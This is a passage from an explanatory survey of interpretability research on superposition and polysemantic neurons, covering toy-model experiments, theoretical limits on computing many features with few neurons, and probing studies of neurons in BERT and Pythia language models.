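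Most of the sparser codes also have a simple structure. At p = 0.12, one of the four shared neurons indicates whether the active feature is among the more important ones. The network represents each of the three more important features with a different pair of the remaining three neurons, and each of the three less important features with a single one. The code for eight features extends this pattern, with sets of three neurons in place of pairs. At p = 0.04 and below, each feature corresponds to a pair of neurons, and five neurons have exactly ten pairs. This code is fragile because different combinations of features can activate the same neurons. For example, if one feature uses neurons 1 and 2 and another uses neurons 3 and 4, together they activate the same four neurons as a feature that uses 1 and 3 and another that uses 2 and 4. Elhage and colleagues couldn't find a simple description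 of the code at p = 0.15.

The neurons become polysemantic one group at a time as features get sparser, and the same network can contain both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons. The researchers could read the codes directly from the rows of W, which they couldn't do in the linear bottleneck.

A serious weakness of this experiment, however, is that copying the input doesn't require a nonlinear hidden layer, so the ReLU is only an obstacle. When the hidden layer had a bias, the networks learned to make it positive and the neurons behaved linearly, as in the repaired ±1 code. Without a bias, networks with enough features imitated a bias by averaging over many features. The codes in the table therefore appear only when a network can't avoid its activation function. An MLP layer in a transformer has a bias, and it presumably needs its nonlinearity.

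### Computing while packed

For a task that does need the ReLU, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to output the absolute value of every feature. An active feature now had a strength between −1 and 1, and the network no longer had to use the same matrix to read and write:

h = ReLU(W₁x)

y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

Two neurons can compute one absolute value exactly, because it equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). One neuron handles positive strengths and the other handles negative ones. With three features and six neurons, the trained network used exactly this solution, apart from an arbitrary choice of scale. (Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged, so Elhage and colleagues rescaled each neuron before comparing weights.)

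The next experiment used 100 features and 40 neurons, which is enough for 20 features without sharing. When features were always active (p = 1), every neuron was monosemantic, and they all still were at p = 0.3. A few slightly mixed neurons appeared at p = 0.1. At p = 0.03, a few neurons were highly polysemantic and represented features of low importance. More neurons were highly polysemantic at p = 0.01, and all of them were at p = 0.001.

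The networks were therefore computing with the packed features as well as storing them. Each output depended on a nonlinear function of its feature, and the hidden layer approximated those functions for more features than it could have handled separately. The experiment doesn't show how many functions a layer can compute this way. The loss can't measure the benefit of superposition, because making features sparser changes the task, and losses on different tasks aren't comparable. The researchers also judged by eye how polysemantic each neuron was.

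The choice of importances probably affected where mixing first appeared. Each feature was 0.8 times as important as the one before, so the first 20 features carried about 99% of the total importance. Giving these features their own neurons and crowding the rest into a few others therefore adds little to the loss. If importance fell more slowly, there would be less reason to reserve neurons for a small group of features.

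Many neurons at intermediate sparsity had one feature with a large weight and several with smaller weights. The strongest activations of such a neuron nearly always come from its main feature, while its weaker activations have mixed causes. The neuron would therefore seem monosemantic to anyone who looked only at its strongest activations. Elhage and colleagues noted that researchers had seen the same pattern in language models, but they considered the resemblance only suggestive.

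### Asymmetric superposition

To find out how a shared neuron can contribute to two absolute values, Elhage and colleagues examined the weights of a network with only a little superposition. Most of its neurons used the standard two-neuron solution. The exceptions used what they call asymmetric superposition, in which one neuron weights its two features very differently and a second neuron corrects the resulting error.

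A neuron that handles positive strengths of feature a and negative strengths of feature b produces errors if it simply computes ReLU(a − b) and sends the result to both outputs with a weight of 1. If a = 1 and b = 0, both outputs are 1, but the output for b should be 0. If a = 0 and b = −1, both outputs are again 1, but the output for a should be 0.

The trained network used unequal weights instead. To take the example that the researchers give, the neuron computes

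h = ReLU(2a − b/2)

and its outgoing weights are 1/2 for output a and 2 for output b. If a = 1 alone, then h = 2. Output a receives 1, which is correct, and output b receives 4, which is badly wrong. If b = −1 alone, then h = 1/2. Output b receives 1, which is correct, and output a receives only 1/4. More generally, with incoming weights r and −1/r and outgoing weights 1/r and r, the two false signals are r² and 1/r². The network can't make both small, but it can move nearly all the interference onto one feature.

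A second neuron corrects the large error. It is active when a is positive, and it has a strongly negative weight to output b. If it contributes −5 when a = 1, output b receives 4 − 5 = −1, and the final ReLU sets it to zero.

| Outputs for a and b | a = 1, b = 0 | a = 0, b = −1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Equal weights | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Unequal weights | 1, 4 | 0.25, 1 |
| Unequal weights with inhibition | 1, 0 | 0.25, 1 |

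The inhibition can cause an error when both features are active. If a = 1 and b = −1, the shared neuron has activation 2.5 and sends 5 to output b. The second neuron cancels all of it, so the network misses b. Like the errors of the ±1 code, this error is rare when features are sparse.

The arrangement saves neurons only if the inhibiting neuron also contributes to other outputs. Otherwise, two neurons could serve a and b separately. The pattern leaves a few weights in the network unexplained, which the researchers believe act as small biases that apply only in certain conditions. Shi and colleagues point out that tracing these weights establishes the mechanism only for the toy network that the researchers inspected.

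### The same loss with different neurons

In the experiments so far, neurons became polysemantic when there were more features than neurons, or more than the neurons could compute separately. But too few neurons can't be the only cause. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) gave networks twice as many neurons as features and found that the amount of polysemanticity still depended on how the networks were trained.

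Their main task resembles that of an MLP layer reading from a residual stream that holds more features than it has dimensions. They used 512 features, each active with probability 1/64, so about eight were active at once. A fixed random matrix compressed them into 64 dimensions. The network passed these 64 numbers through 1,024 ReLU neurons and had to recover the strengths of all 512 features. To score a neuron, the researchers activated each feature alone at full strength, then divided the neuron's largest activation by the sum of its activations across all features. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if its score was above 0.999.

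Networks trained with different learning rates, which set the size of each update to the weights, reached the same loss but differed greatly in how readable their neurons were. At low learning rates, many neurons were polysemantic, and most of these responded to most of the features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and five had two. The other four had neurons that narrowly missed the cutoff for being monosemantic.

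In the monosemantic solution, each neuron had a moderately negative bias, which kept it inactive until its feature appeared to have a strength of about 0.4. About eight features are active at once, and random directions in 64 dimensions overlap by about 1/8, so the interference on any one reading is typically around 0.2. Most apparent strengths below 0.4 are therefore likely to be false signals. Making features four times rarer reduced the interference and lowered the cutoff to about 0.3. Adding a second neuron for the same feature made the estimate more accurate at high strengths, because a single ReLU neuron allows only one bend in the graph of output against input and the second neuron added another.

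Jermyn and colleagues steered training by starting the biases near −1, so low that no neuron was active and no learning could take place. They then slowly decayed the biases towards zero until neurons began to respond, and turned the decay off for the second half of training. The resulting networks were highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tried, with about the same loss as before. When a neuron first starts to respond, only the inputs that excite it most can affect it, which may be why it tends to settle on one feature.

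Even these networks kept a band of 65 highly polysemantic neurons. With 32 input dimensions instead of 64, the band had 33 neurons, and with 128 it had 130. Together these neurons computed an almost linear function that raised each output slightly in proportion to the apparent strength of its feature. This helps because a weak reading is sometimes genuine, so the best estimate is a little above zero. A linear function of 64 numbers needs only about 64 neurons, which accounts for the band's approximate size, but the researchers couldn't explain why it always had slightly more neurons than there were input dimensions. These neurons seem to be mixed because the function they compute involves all the features at once.

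The equal losses depended on having enough neurons. With 256, 384 or 512 neurons, the networks that started with negative biases did slightly worse than the more polysemantic ones, and with more than 512 they did slightly better. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively conclude that mixing compensates for a shortage of neurons. On this view, training can also produce mixing when it isn't useful.

Sparsity also had the opposite effect from the one in the experiments of Elhage and colleagues, where neurons became more polysemantic as features became sparser. Here, neurons became more polysemantic as features became more common, and almost no monosemantic neurons were left once about 128 features were active at a time, twice the number of input dimensions. The two results are compatible because the networks had different limits. The earlier networks had too few neurons, and sparse features can share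 neurons with little interference. The networks here had plenty of neurons but a narrow input, so frequent features interfered too much for a neuron to pick out a single one.

The findings didn't fully extend to other tasks and activation functions. When the networks calculated absolute values, the more monosemantic ones had a lower loss. In that task, a negative starting bias made neurons monosemantic only when combined with a high learning rate or a slow decay. GELU neurons also became monosemantic, but only when the starting bias was close to −1, near the lowest point of the GELU curve. The researchers never worked out what the most polysemantic networks were doing, even though they knew every feature in the data.

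### Mixed neurons with room to spare

*The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) also gives a small example in which neurons mix features even though there are enough neurons to represent them separately. The task is to decide which of four quadrants a point (x, y) lies in. One hand-built network is monosemantic, with four first-layer neurons that respond to positive x, negative x, positive y and negative y. When the researchers trained a network of the same size, two of its first-layer neurons each depended mainly on one coordinate and the other two mixed both. The researchers also built a polysemantic network by hand, with three first-layer neurons. They caution that these labels depend on the choice of features. If the features were x + y and x − y instead of x and y, the first hand-built network would be polysemantic and the second monosemantic.

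In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) propose a general mechanism for such cases, which they call incidental polysemanticity. A network starts with random weights, so one neuron may by chance have the strongest connection to each of two unrelated features, such as dogs and airplanes. Training can then strengthen both connections until the neuron represents both features, even if other neurons are idle.

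The preliminary report *Incidental polysemanticity* works this out for n features and m hidden units, with m at least as large as n. The network is like the linear bottleneck with a ReLU readout, but has no biases, and each training input contains exactly one feature at strength 1. The loss also includes a penalty proportional to the total size of the hidden activations, which gives the hidden layer a privileged basis.

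Each feature starts with small random weights to all m units. Leaving aside interference and constant factors, a weight w of a feature changes at the rate

d|w|/dt = (1 − L²)|w| − λ

where L is the length of the feature's whole weight vector and λ is the strength of the penalty. The first term comes from the need to reproduce the feature, and it is larger for larger weights. The second is the same for every weight that isn't already zero. Weights above λ/(1 − L²) therefore grow and smaller ones shrink. As weights disappear, L gets closer to 1 and this threshold rises, which eliminates more of them until only one is left. The unit with the largest starting weight usually wins.

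Two features have the same winning unit with probability 1/m. If the two weights have the same sign, each feature produces a false reading of the other, and one or both weights quickly fall to zero. If the signs are opposite, the result is the ±1 code. The final ReLU removes the negative reading, so the pair adds nothing to the loss and both features stay. There are about n²/2 pairs of features, and half of the collisions have opposite signs, so the expected number of mixed units is about n²/(4m).

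With 256 features, this formula predicts 64 mixed units when there are 256 units and four when there are 4,096. The researchers trained networks across this range, and the counts closely followed the formula. Bringing the predicted number below one would take more than 16,000 units, so adding width is an inefficient remedy. The researchers suggest a more efficient one. They would duplicate a mixed unit, halve the outgoing weights, add a little noise to each copy's incoming weights, and continue training in the hope that each copy takes over one feature.

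These units are polysemantic, but their features aren't in superposition, because there are no more features than units. Counting polysemantic neurons in a trained network therefore can't show that the network represents more features than it has neurons. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from a shortage of dimensions rather than other causes.

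A theorem in *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) suggests that neurons can also specialise from random starting weights. It applies to a two-layer ReLU network whose hidden-layer weights start very small and whose output-layer weights start at zero. Early in training, the network's output is close to zero, so the neurons hardly affect one another, and each specialises along a path that depends on its own starting direction. The theorem covers only early training in a simplified setting, so it doesn't rule out neurons mixing features later.

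The evidence for incidental polysemanticity is limited because the training inputs never contained two features at once, so sharing a unit did not increase the loss. A commenter on *Incidental polysemanticity* predicted that mixing would fall sharply, probably to zero, if features were active together often enough and training lasted long enough. The researchers agreed that this was worth testing, but replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together. The arithmetic for the ±1 code partly supports their reply, because packing a pair of sparse features together adds so little to the loss that training would do little to separate them. The penalty on activations is also uncommon in practice, though Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can have the same effect.

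The hidden units in this model also have no ReLU. The mixed pairs survive because one feature makes the unit positive and the other makes it negative, and a ReLU would set the negative value to zero. The calculation therefore doesn't carry over directly to an MLP layer with ReLU neurons. It may apply better to gated neurons such as SwiGLU, whose outputs can be positive or negative.

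## How many features can a layer of neurons compute at once?

Elhage and colleagues' work on absolute-value networks did not establish how many functions a layer can compute. According to later mathematical work, the number is far smaller than the number of features that a layer of the same width can store.

For storage, the limit comes from interference. Suppose a space of m dimensions stores n binary features along random directions of length 1, and k of the features are active. The reading of an inactive feature is the sum of its direction's overlaps with the k active directions. Each overlap is as likely to be positive as negative. Its square averages 1/m, because the squared components of a vector of length 1 along m perpendicular axes add up to 1. When independent errors are added, their average squares add too, so the typical size of the false reading is

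√(k/m)

| Width m | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 768 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| 3,072 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 12,288 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Making the layer four times as wide halves the interference. The number of stored features, n, doesn't appear in the formula and matters only because more inactive features mean more chances of an unusually large false reading. The largest of n readings is about √(2 ln n) times the typical size. With 10 active features and 3,072 dimensions, the largest is about 0.27 for 50,000 stored features and 0.30 for a million. A threshold of 1/2 would separate active features from inactive ones in both cases. For a fixed k, the number of features that fit therefore grows exponentially with the width.

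Computing new features is harder because the layer has to combine the right inputs for every output, and the false signals it produces can become inputs to the next computation.

### The AND of every pair

The AND of two binary features is a new feature that is active only when both are. A language model might use one to detect text that is both in French and about cooking. A single ReLU neuron can compute an AND exactly, as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). But 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, so a layer with one neuron per pair would need 499,500 neurons.

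*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proved that far fewer neurons can be enough when few inputs are active at once. In its construction, each neuron connects to a random subset of the input features with weights of 1 and has a bias of −1. The neuron's activation is therefore one less than the number of active features in its subset, or zero if none are active. The readout for "1 AND 2" averages the activations of the neurons that connect to both feature 1 and feature 2.

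For example, if each possible connection between 1,000 features and 8,000 neurons has a 5% chance of existing, then each neuron connects to about 50 features, so it is highly polysemantic. Any two features share about 20 neurons.

| Active features | Activations of the 20 neurons shared by 1 and 2 | Average reading of "1 AND 2" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | All 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | All 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | About one neuron also connects to 3 and has activation 1 | 0.05 |
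| 3 and 4 | A neuron has activation 1 only if it connects to both (1 in 400) | 0.0025 |
| 1, 3 and 4 | About two neurons connect to 3 or 4 | 0.10 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | All 1, except about one with activation 2 | 1.05 |

The bias keeps a neuron inactive when only one of its features is active. A false signal therefore arises only when one of the pair's 20 neurons also connects to another active feature, and averaging over all 20 weakens it. Among half a million pairs, a few will by chance share most of their neurons with a third feature. Guaranteeing a small error for every pair on every input requires a larger layer.

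To get that guarantee, Hänni and colleagues set the probability of a connection to log² n/√m. Two features then share about log⁴ n neurons, regardless of the layer's width. The chance that one of these neurons also connects to a given third feature falls as 1/√m. If at most k features are active, the false reading is of order k² log² n/√m when one feature in the pair is active and k³ log⁴ n/m when neither is. For a fixed k, a width of about log⁸ n/ε² keeps every error below ε.

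The number of pairs grows as n², so the saving is enormous for large enough n, but it may not be at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues point out that for a million features, log₂⁸ n is about 25 billion, only 20 times smaller than the number of pairs. For 1,000 features, it is about 97 million, nearly 200 times the number of pairs. The theorem leaves out constant factors that could change these figures a lot.

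It also assumes that the layer receives each feature as a separate number. An MLP layer in a transformer reads from a residual stream in which the features already overlap, so each connection brings in some interference. For this case, the theorem gives a width of about √n/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. (The paper's abstract gives n^(2/3), which is larger.)

Hänni and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights and no biases makes all the ANDs readable. "1 AND 2" can be read by comparing the average activation of neurons whose weights for features 1 and 2 have the same sign with that of neurons whose weights have opposite signs. If the weights come from a standard normal distribution and only feature 1 is active, both averages are 0.40, so their difference is zero. When both features are active, the averages are 0.80 and 0.33, a difference of 0.47.

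This result makes it more plausible that training could find such solutions, because a network has something to build on from the start. But it also weakens the evidence from probes, the simple classifiers that researchers often train to read a property from a model's activations, because a probe could find an AND in a layer that has never used it. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this may be why Marks (2024) could read arbitrary XORs (whether exactly one of two properties holds) from language models.

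In a deep network, each layer's readings are the next layer's inputs, and their errors can compound. A threshold that separates active from inactive cases isn't enough, because the gap between them may be so small that no MLP layer can make the AND of two such features separable. Hänni and colleagues therefore require every reading to be within ε of the correct value, and they alternate computing layers with error-correction layers, which rewrite the same features with less interference. For a fixed k, a network of width m can then emulate a circuit with about m^1.5 logic gates per layer, using twice as many layers as the circuit. Shi and colleagues note that the argument for this result is only a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

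Trained models may correct errors too. Heimersheim and Mendel found in 2023 that small changes to the activations of GPT-2 small often have very little effect on its output. Hänni and colleagues regard this as weak evidence of error correction. In more recent perturbation experiments, cited in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim reported error correction for specific features in large language models.

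### Why parameters are the tighter limit

Computing the AND of every pair is a single fixed task. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, instead asked what a network needs to compute any list of F ANDs.

Their lower bound comes from counting. If one architecture can compute every possible list of ANDs, it needs a different parameter setting for each list. A given set of F pairs can appear in F! orders, so the parameters must hold at least log₂ F! bits, which is roughly F log₂ F. For a million ANDs, this is about 18.5 million bits. A network with a fixed number of m by m matrices and a fixed number of bits per parameter can store a number of bits proportional to m², so its width must be at least of order √(F log F). With a single matrix and 8 bits per parameter, a million ANDs would need at least 1,520 neurons.

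The bound keeps this form even if the network is wrong on a fixed fraction of the test inputs, as long as that fraction is below one half. It also holds for any activation function.

A network with m neurons per layer can compute at most about m²/log m arbitrary outputs, although it can store exponentially many features. A random direction is enough to store a feature, but to compute an arbitrary AND, the weights must record which two inputs to combine. The two matrices of an MLP layer in GPT-2 small contain about 4.7 million weights. If each weight holds 8 usable bits, they can specify an arbitrary list of at most about 1.9 million ANDs, or roughly 630 per neuron.

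The construction of Hänni and colleagues doesn't break this limit, even though its width can be far below √F for large n, because its task never changes. The weights therefore don't need to record any choice, which is why even random weights work. The readout selects a particular AND, and the neuron count doesn't include the readout. The lower bound also doesn't rule out a much smaller network for one particular function, since those weights wouldn't need to record a choice either. The bound may be less relevant to a language model, which can learn whatever set of features is convenient, than to a network that must be able to compute any list.

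Adler and Shavit also designed networks that come close to the limit, with about √F log F neurons, F log² F parameters and a constant number of layers. They assign each AND a random set of neurons, called an output channel, and send both of the AND's inputs to that channel. With a bias of −1, the neurons in the channel respond fully only when both inputs are active. The network then averages over each channel, writes the results in a new random code, and sets values below 1/2 to zero, so no error reaches the next computation.

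Output channels work well when each input contributes to only a few ANDs. An input that contributes to more than F^(1/4) of them would activate too many channels at once, so the design handles such inputs separately, giving each a reusable code similar to the random connections of Hänni and colleagues. The basic design also allows only two active inputs. Allowing k active inputs multiplies the required network size by about k·2ᵏ·log n, where k·2ᵏ is 10,240 when k is 10.

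### Many small circuits in one network

A language model presumably computes more complicated things than ANDs. In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) extended the idea from logic gates to many small neural networks sharing one large network. They concluded that the number of small networks that fit depends on their total number of parameters rather than neurons. Some of the mathematics was wrong, because errors in their design grew too quickly from layer to layer, and Linsefors and Bushnaq published a corrected design in *Circuits in Superposition 2*.

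Suppose there are T small circuits, each with d neurons per layer, and the large network has m neurons per layer. At most k circuits are active on any input. The large network stores several copies of each small neuron, each on a different large-network neuron, and estimates the small neuron's activation by averaging the copies. Small neurons from the same circuit never share a large-network neuron, because they are often active together. Any two small neurons from different circuits share at most one, so with ten copies, an interfering small neuron can change the average by at most a tenth of the interfering neuron's activation.

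In the first layer, the typical error is about √(kd/m), much as in the storage calculation. The more serious error appears in the second layer. An inactive circuit has no activations of its own, but its weights are still part of the large network's weight matrix. Small false signals spill into the inactive circuits, pass through their weights, and return to the active circuits as noise. The design limits this by requiring each inactive circuit to ignore small disturbances, so that the ReLU silences every neuron that only inactive circuits use. The remaining noise is about

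√(kTd²/m²)

All the small circuits combined have Td² weights per layer, and the large network has m². The circuits must therefore have fewer parameters in total than the network that contains them. Keeping the error small in every circuit on every input limits T to at most about m²/(k²d²), ignoring logarithmic factors. Adler and Shavit found a similar dependence on m² by counting bits, while here it comes from noise. This agreement makes it more likely that the limit applies beyond either construction.

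*Rotations in Superposition* describes a test of the design with hand-coded weights, in which the small circuits rotate two-dimensional inputs. The design worked when T(d/m)² was below about 0.004, but this left little room for superposition in networks small enough to run on a laptop. The circuits share neurons only if T is greater than m/d, so at this cutoff the large network must be at least 250 times as wide as each circuit before sharing lets it run more circuits. If the cutoff also held for circuits with four neurons per layer, a network 3,072 neurons wide could run about 2,360 of them, compared with 768 without sharing.

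### The compressed-computation model

None of these constructions shows that training would find such weights. For a time, a toy model seemed to provide an example. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, wanted a network with known contents to test a method for splitting weights into components. They trained a layer of 50 ReLU neurons on 100 sparse features with strengths between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix placed the features in a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions, and the network had to output

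yᵢ = xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ)

The residual stream supplies xᵢ, so the neurons apparently only need to compute 100 ReLU functions. The simplest solution computes 50 of them perfectly, with one neuron each, and ignores the rest. An ignored feature has an average squared error of 1/6 when it is active, so the average error over all 100 features is 0.0833. The trained network reached an error of about 0.06 and treated all the features similarly, as if it were computing 100 functions with 50 neurons.

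Braun and colleagues suspected from the start that the solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should, so they called it compressed computation instead.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, a reanalysis that they first posted in 2025, traced the advantage to the residual stream. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions overlap by about 0.03, so each active feature leaks slightly into every other output. The neurons have to cancel this leakage as well as compute the ReLUs. The model is therefore equivalent to a plain layer of 50 neurons with the target

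y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the mixing matrix M contains the overlaps with their signs reversed.

The mixing term makes the task easier for a layer with too few neurons. Fifty neurons can change the output along only 50 directions. If M is zero and one feature is active at a time, the target outputs are spread equally over 100 perpendicular directions. Any choice of 50 directions then misses half of the total squared output, so no set of weights can get the loss below 0.0833. The mixing term makes the target outputs larger along some directions and smaller along others. For positive inputs, the 50 weakest directions then contain only about a quarter of the total squared output, which gives a rough estimate of about 0.06 for the loss.

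Bhagat and colleagues' experiments agree with this account. When they set M to zero, the trained network no longer beat the simple solution on sparse inputs. When they replaced M with random numbers, the loss fell as the numbers' standard deviation increased to about 0.03, then rose again. To check whether the mixing merely helped training find a good solution, they also took a network trained with mixing and continued training it without mixing. The loss immediately returned to the simple solution's level or above. The neurons mostly read from and wrote to the 50 directions that the mixing had strengthened.

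Shi and colleagues didn't fully work out the network's mechanism. Weights they derived from M alone also beat 0.0833, but by less than the trained network did. They add that the curves come from single training runs, without error bars. Even so, the result with M set to zero is enough to remove the original evidence for computation in superposition.

The reanalysis also explained why the solution had seemed to depend so little on sparsity. Networks trained on sparse inputs learn a different solution from networks trained on dense inputs, but Braun and colleagues had tested each network only at the sparsity it was trained on, which hid the difference.

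### Does training find such solutions?

A commenter on the 2025 version suggested that the training objective was part of the problem. Computation in superposition does many things with low precision, but squared error penalizes imprecision on every output. The commenter proposed a loss that penalizes large errors more heavily, outputs closer to yes or no, or a task with several steps.

The suggestion about the loss was right. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection, so that the target was exactly ReLU(x), and trained 50 neurons on 100 features with p = 0.02. With squared error, the network still computed half the functions and ignored the rest. When they minimised the fourth power of the error instead, it computed all 100 about equally well. The simple solution of computing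 only half the functions had a fourth-power loss about 28 times as high as this network's.

The choice of loss matters because sharing neurons replaces a few complete failures with many small errors. One error of size 1 and 100 errors of size 0.1 have the same total squared error, but with the fourth power, the small errors add up to 100 times less than the large one. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 gave similar solutions. Linsefors (2026) argues that squared error is unusually bad for training any toy model of superposition. The linear bottleneck did pack features under squared error, but it had a ReLU after the readout to remove negative interference, and this network doesn't.

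The learned code resembles the one that Hänni and colleagues designed. Each feature strongly excites five to seven neurons, and each neuron encodes 10 to 12 features. The readout is close to the linear map that best undoes the incoming weights. To check that the set of neurons identifies a feature, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations caused by one feature onto the neurons of another. The strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested.

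They could also recover most of the network's performance from a list of which neurons each feature uses and three numbers: one weight for those neurons, another for the rest, and a scale for the readout. This version's loss was 1.13 times the trained network's. A code they designed did about as well, so the assignment of neurons to features seems to matter little. The remaining gap comes from variation in the trained weights, which they couldn't fully explain.

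This is good evidence that training can find computation in superposition, but the task is easy. When a single feature is active, the ReLU in each of its neurons already performs the required operation, passing positive strengths and blocking negative ones. The network doesn't have to combine features, as it would to compute an AND. Its outputs are also systematically too small, averaging about 0.81 of the correct value, because shrinking them reduces interference on inactive features.

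Some evidence comes from tasks that do combine features. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained small two-layer networks on sparse ANDs and found output channels in the learned weights, as the earlier theory had proposed. In *Compressed Computation: Dense Circuits in a Toy Model of the Universal-AND Problem*, Newgas (2025) trained a single layer, with a trainable readout, on the ANDs of all pairs. That network spread each computation widely across its neurons, whereas the designs of Hänni and colleagues use sparse connections. Training can therefore find more than one way to share neurons, and a mathematical construction doesn't reliably predict which one a network will use.

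All of these networks are also too shallow to test the hardest part of the theory. In Linsefors and Bushnaq's design, the largest errors don't appear until the second layer, so a network with one computing layer doesn't have to control them. A language model with dozens of MLP layers would have to control them if it computes in superposition throughout.

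## Do single neurons in small language models respond to unrelated things?

Many do, although researchers have also found some that seem to respond to a single property. The evidence is less direct than in toy models, where researchers choose the features and can check which ones each neuron represents, because nobody has a complete list of the features in a language model. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers either read the text that activates it or choose a property in advance and look for neurons that track it. Both methods can make a neuron that responds to several unrelated things look as if it responds to only one.

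### Reading the strongest examples

The simplest way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run a large collection of text through the model and read the passages that activate the neuron most strongly. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried this on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and got different answers from different collections. In text from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they began with a date and described an event. In novels, they described characters taking a document out of a briefcase or a walkie-talkie out of a coat.

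Two people then looked for shared patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were random samples. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of the random sets. But they also found one in 82% of the sets that most activated a random direction, which is an arbitrary weighted mix of all the neurons. Across four collections of text, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

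Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ones furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction form a different cluster in each collection.

The "neurons" in this experiment were the 768 coordinates of BERT's final output vector at a marker token that stands for the whole sentence. These are more like coordinates of the residual stream than MLP neurons, so the experiment doesn't establish that MLP neurons are polysemantic. The problem with the method also applies to MLP neurons, because a neuron may respond to a hundred phrases even if its strongest examples all come from one of them.

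### Probing with a few neurons

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, started from the property instead. They trained probes to predict a property of the text from the activations of an MLP layer, but allowed each probe to use at most k neurons. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the activations, the probe computes

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + c

where no more than k of the weights are nonzero, and it predicts that the property is present when the score is high enough. If one neuron predicts French text nearly as well as hundreds do, the model may have a dedicated neuron for French. If the probe needs several neurons, the model may spread the property over them.

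Choosing the neurons is the hard part, because a layer of 2,048 neurons contains about 1.4 billion sets of three. The researchers first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between text with the property and text without it. For small k, they then used an algorithm that provably finds the best set among those neurons. For larger k, they trained a probe on many neurons and repeatedly dropped the ones with the smallest weights.

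They measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision (the fraction of the probe's detections that are correct) and recall (the fraction of true cases that it detects):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A good score can be misleading if the test data leave out cases that the probe would misclassify. One neuron scored above 0.95 at detecting the titles of research papers, but titles accounted for fewer than half of its activations. The rest came from section headings, which were too rare in the random sample of other text to affect the score much.

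The researchers looked for more than 100 properties, including languages, parts of speech and facts about people, in seven language models ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The models belong to the Pythia family, made by the research group EleutherAI.

### Compound words in early layers

Gurnee and colleagues found some of the clearest mixed neurons while searching for ones that detect compound words. The phrase "social security" means something quite different from its two words, but the model receives them as separate tokens, so detecting the pair in an early layer would be useful. They chose 21 such phrases and looked for neurons that responded to both words together but not to either word in other pairs.

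Many neurons did this almost perfectly on the test data. But on a much wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Neuron 111 in layer 1 of the smallest model, for example, responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a search of 10 billion tokens, however, 16 of its 20 strongest responses were to the letters "he" in German words that start with "Schönhe".

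None of these neurons can identify its phrase alone, but a few of them together can. Suppose "social security" activates three neurons at strength 1 each, and every other phrase activates at most one of them, at a strength of up to 2. An activation of 1 in any one neuron could come from many phrases. But the three activations add up to 3 for "social security" and at most 2 for any other phrase, so a threshold of 2.5 on the sum distinguishes "social security" from all the others.

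Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that together detect the phrase "social security". Other text sometimes activated an individual neuron more strongly than the phrase did, but the sum of the three activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from all the other text they observed. Hänni and colleagues use the same principle in their constructions when they average over neurons that two features share.

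Two-word phrases are especially easy to represent in superposition. Each position has only one pair of current and previous tokens, so two such phrases can't be active there at once. This avoids the most serious errors in the toy models, which came from features that were active together. A phrase is also either present or absent, so later layers only have to distinguish a high value from a low one. Whether a text is in French may depend on many small clues, which makes that feature harder to separate from interference.

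The researchers believe this was the first example of neuron superposition in a real language model. It's good evidence that neurons share phrases. One gap is that "social security" is the AND of a previous token and a current token, and a theorem by Hänni and colleagues implies that a probe could read that AND even from a wide enough layer of random neurons.

The other gap is that superposition requires more features than neurons, but 21 phrases are far fewer than the neurons in a layer. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the total number of features must be much larger. GPT-3, for example, has about 5 million neurons and can probably recognise more people than that. Most names take several tokens, so the model has to combine tokens to identify one person. The argument is plausible, but it isn't a count of the features any layer represents.

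### Neurons for French and for Go code

The middle layers contained neurons that seemed much simpler. To find neurons that respond to a property of a whole passage, such as its language, Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over the passage before training the probe. They found single neurons that were active almost only in French text, in code written in the language Go, or in documents from the US Patent Office. Many programming languages use the word "return", but the Go neuron responded to it only in Go code.

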